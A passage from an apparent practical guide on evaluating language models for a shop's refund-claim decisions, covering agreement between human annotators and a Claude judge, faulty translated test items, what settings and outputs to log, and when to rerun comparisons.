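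The category itself was usable. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at κ = 0.659, excluding cases they found unclear. Claude's original prompt had used a broader definition and told it to look for evidence of every kind of failure. When Beesetty gave Claude the same instructions as the human annotators, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636.

The reported causes also depended on the order in which the software checked for them. Half of the failures showed signs of more than one cause, and the share assigned to this cause ranged from 26% to 76% as the order changed. *ArgGYM* has a milder form of this problem because it counts an answer with both a wrong judgment and a missing item only as a wrong judgment. Items were therefore missing more often than the table shows.

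Some of the disagreements came from faulty test questions. The Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems were missing the words saying that certain puppies had spots. In one, the remaining text implied 11%, but the answer key gave 89%. On these problems, Claude often blamed the models' reasoning, while the native speakers usually did not.

For the shop, two members of staff could independently check about 100 records, answering "yes", "no" or "unclear" to narrow questions such as whether the quoted rule applies to the claim. A model judge should get the same instructions and examples, and be able to report several faults per record. If the staff disagree with each other, the question needs revising, but if only the judge disagrees, the problem is in its prompt. Repeated disagreement on similar claims is a reason to check whether the recorded correct decision is wrong.

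### What to log and when to test again

Even in a careful study, settings can go unrecorded. Beesetty did not record the token limit for runs before 21 August 2026 and had to infer it from the provider's default. One output stopped mid-sentence after 28,176 characters, with no marker that it was incomplete. Deveci and colleagues, by contrast, stored the versions of the problem set, prompt and scoring code with their results.

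For every live claim, the shop should keep:

- the exact model version, reasoning effort, token limit and other settings
- the versions of the prompt, schema, refund policy, parser and decision code
- the raw output, the token count and the service's stated reason for stopping
- every retry or repair, with the decision before and after it
- the final decision, and any change by staff with their reason

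The full comparison needs to be repeated for each new model version, because even a minor upgrade can shift the results, as it did with Sunkavalli's essay marks. It also needs to be repeated after changes to the prompt, the schema or the software that sends it, since Google's software kit once reordered fields without notice. A new policy or product line requires new test claims too.

Hosted models can change without notice, so the shop should also rerun a fixed set of 50 claims every week. If identical runs normally change 10% of the decisions, 11 or more changes out of 50 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A set this small will miss a loss of a few points. Between runs, the shop can track how many outputs are cut off or refused, how many claims go to staff and how many decisions staff overturn. If any of these rises suddenly, the shop should run the full comparison again and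 add the overturned claims to the test set as a separate group.
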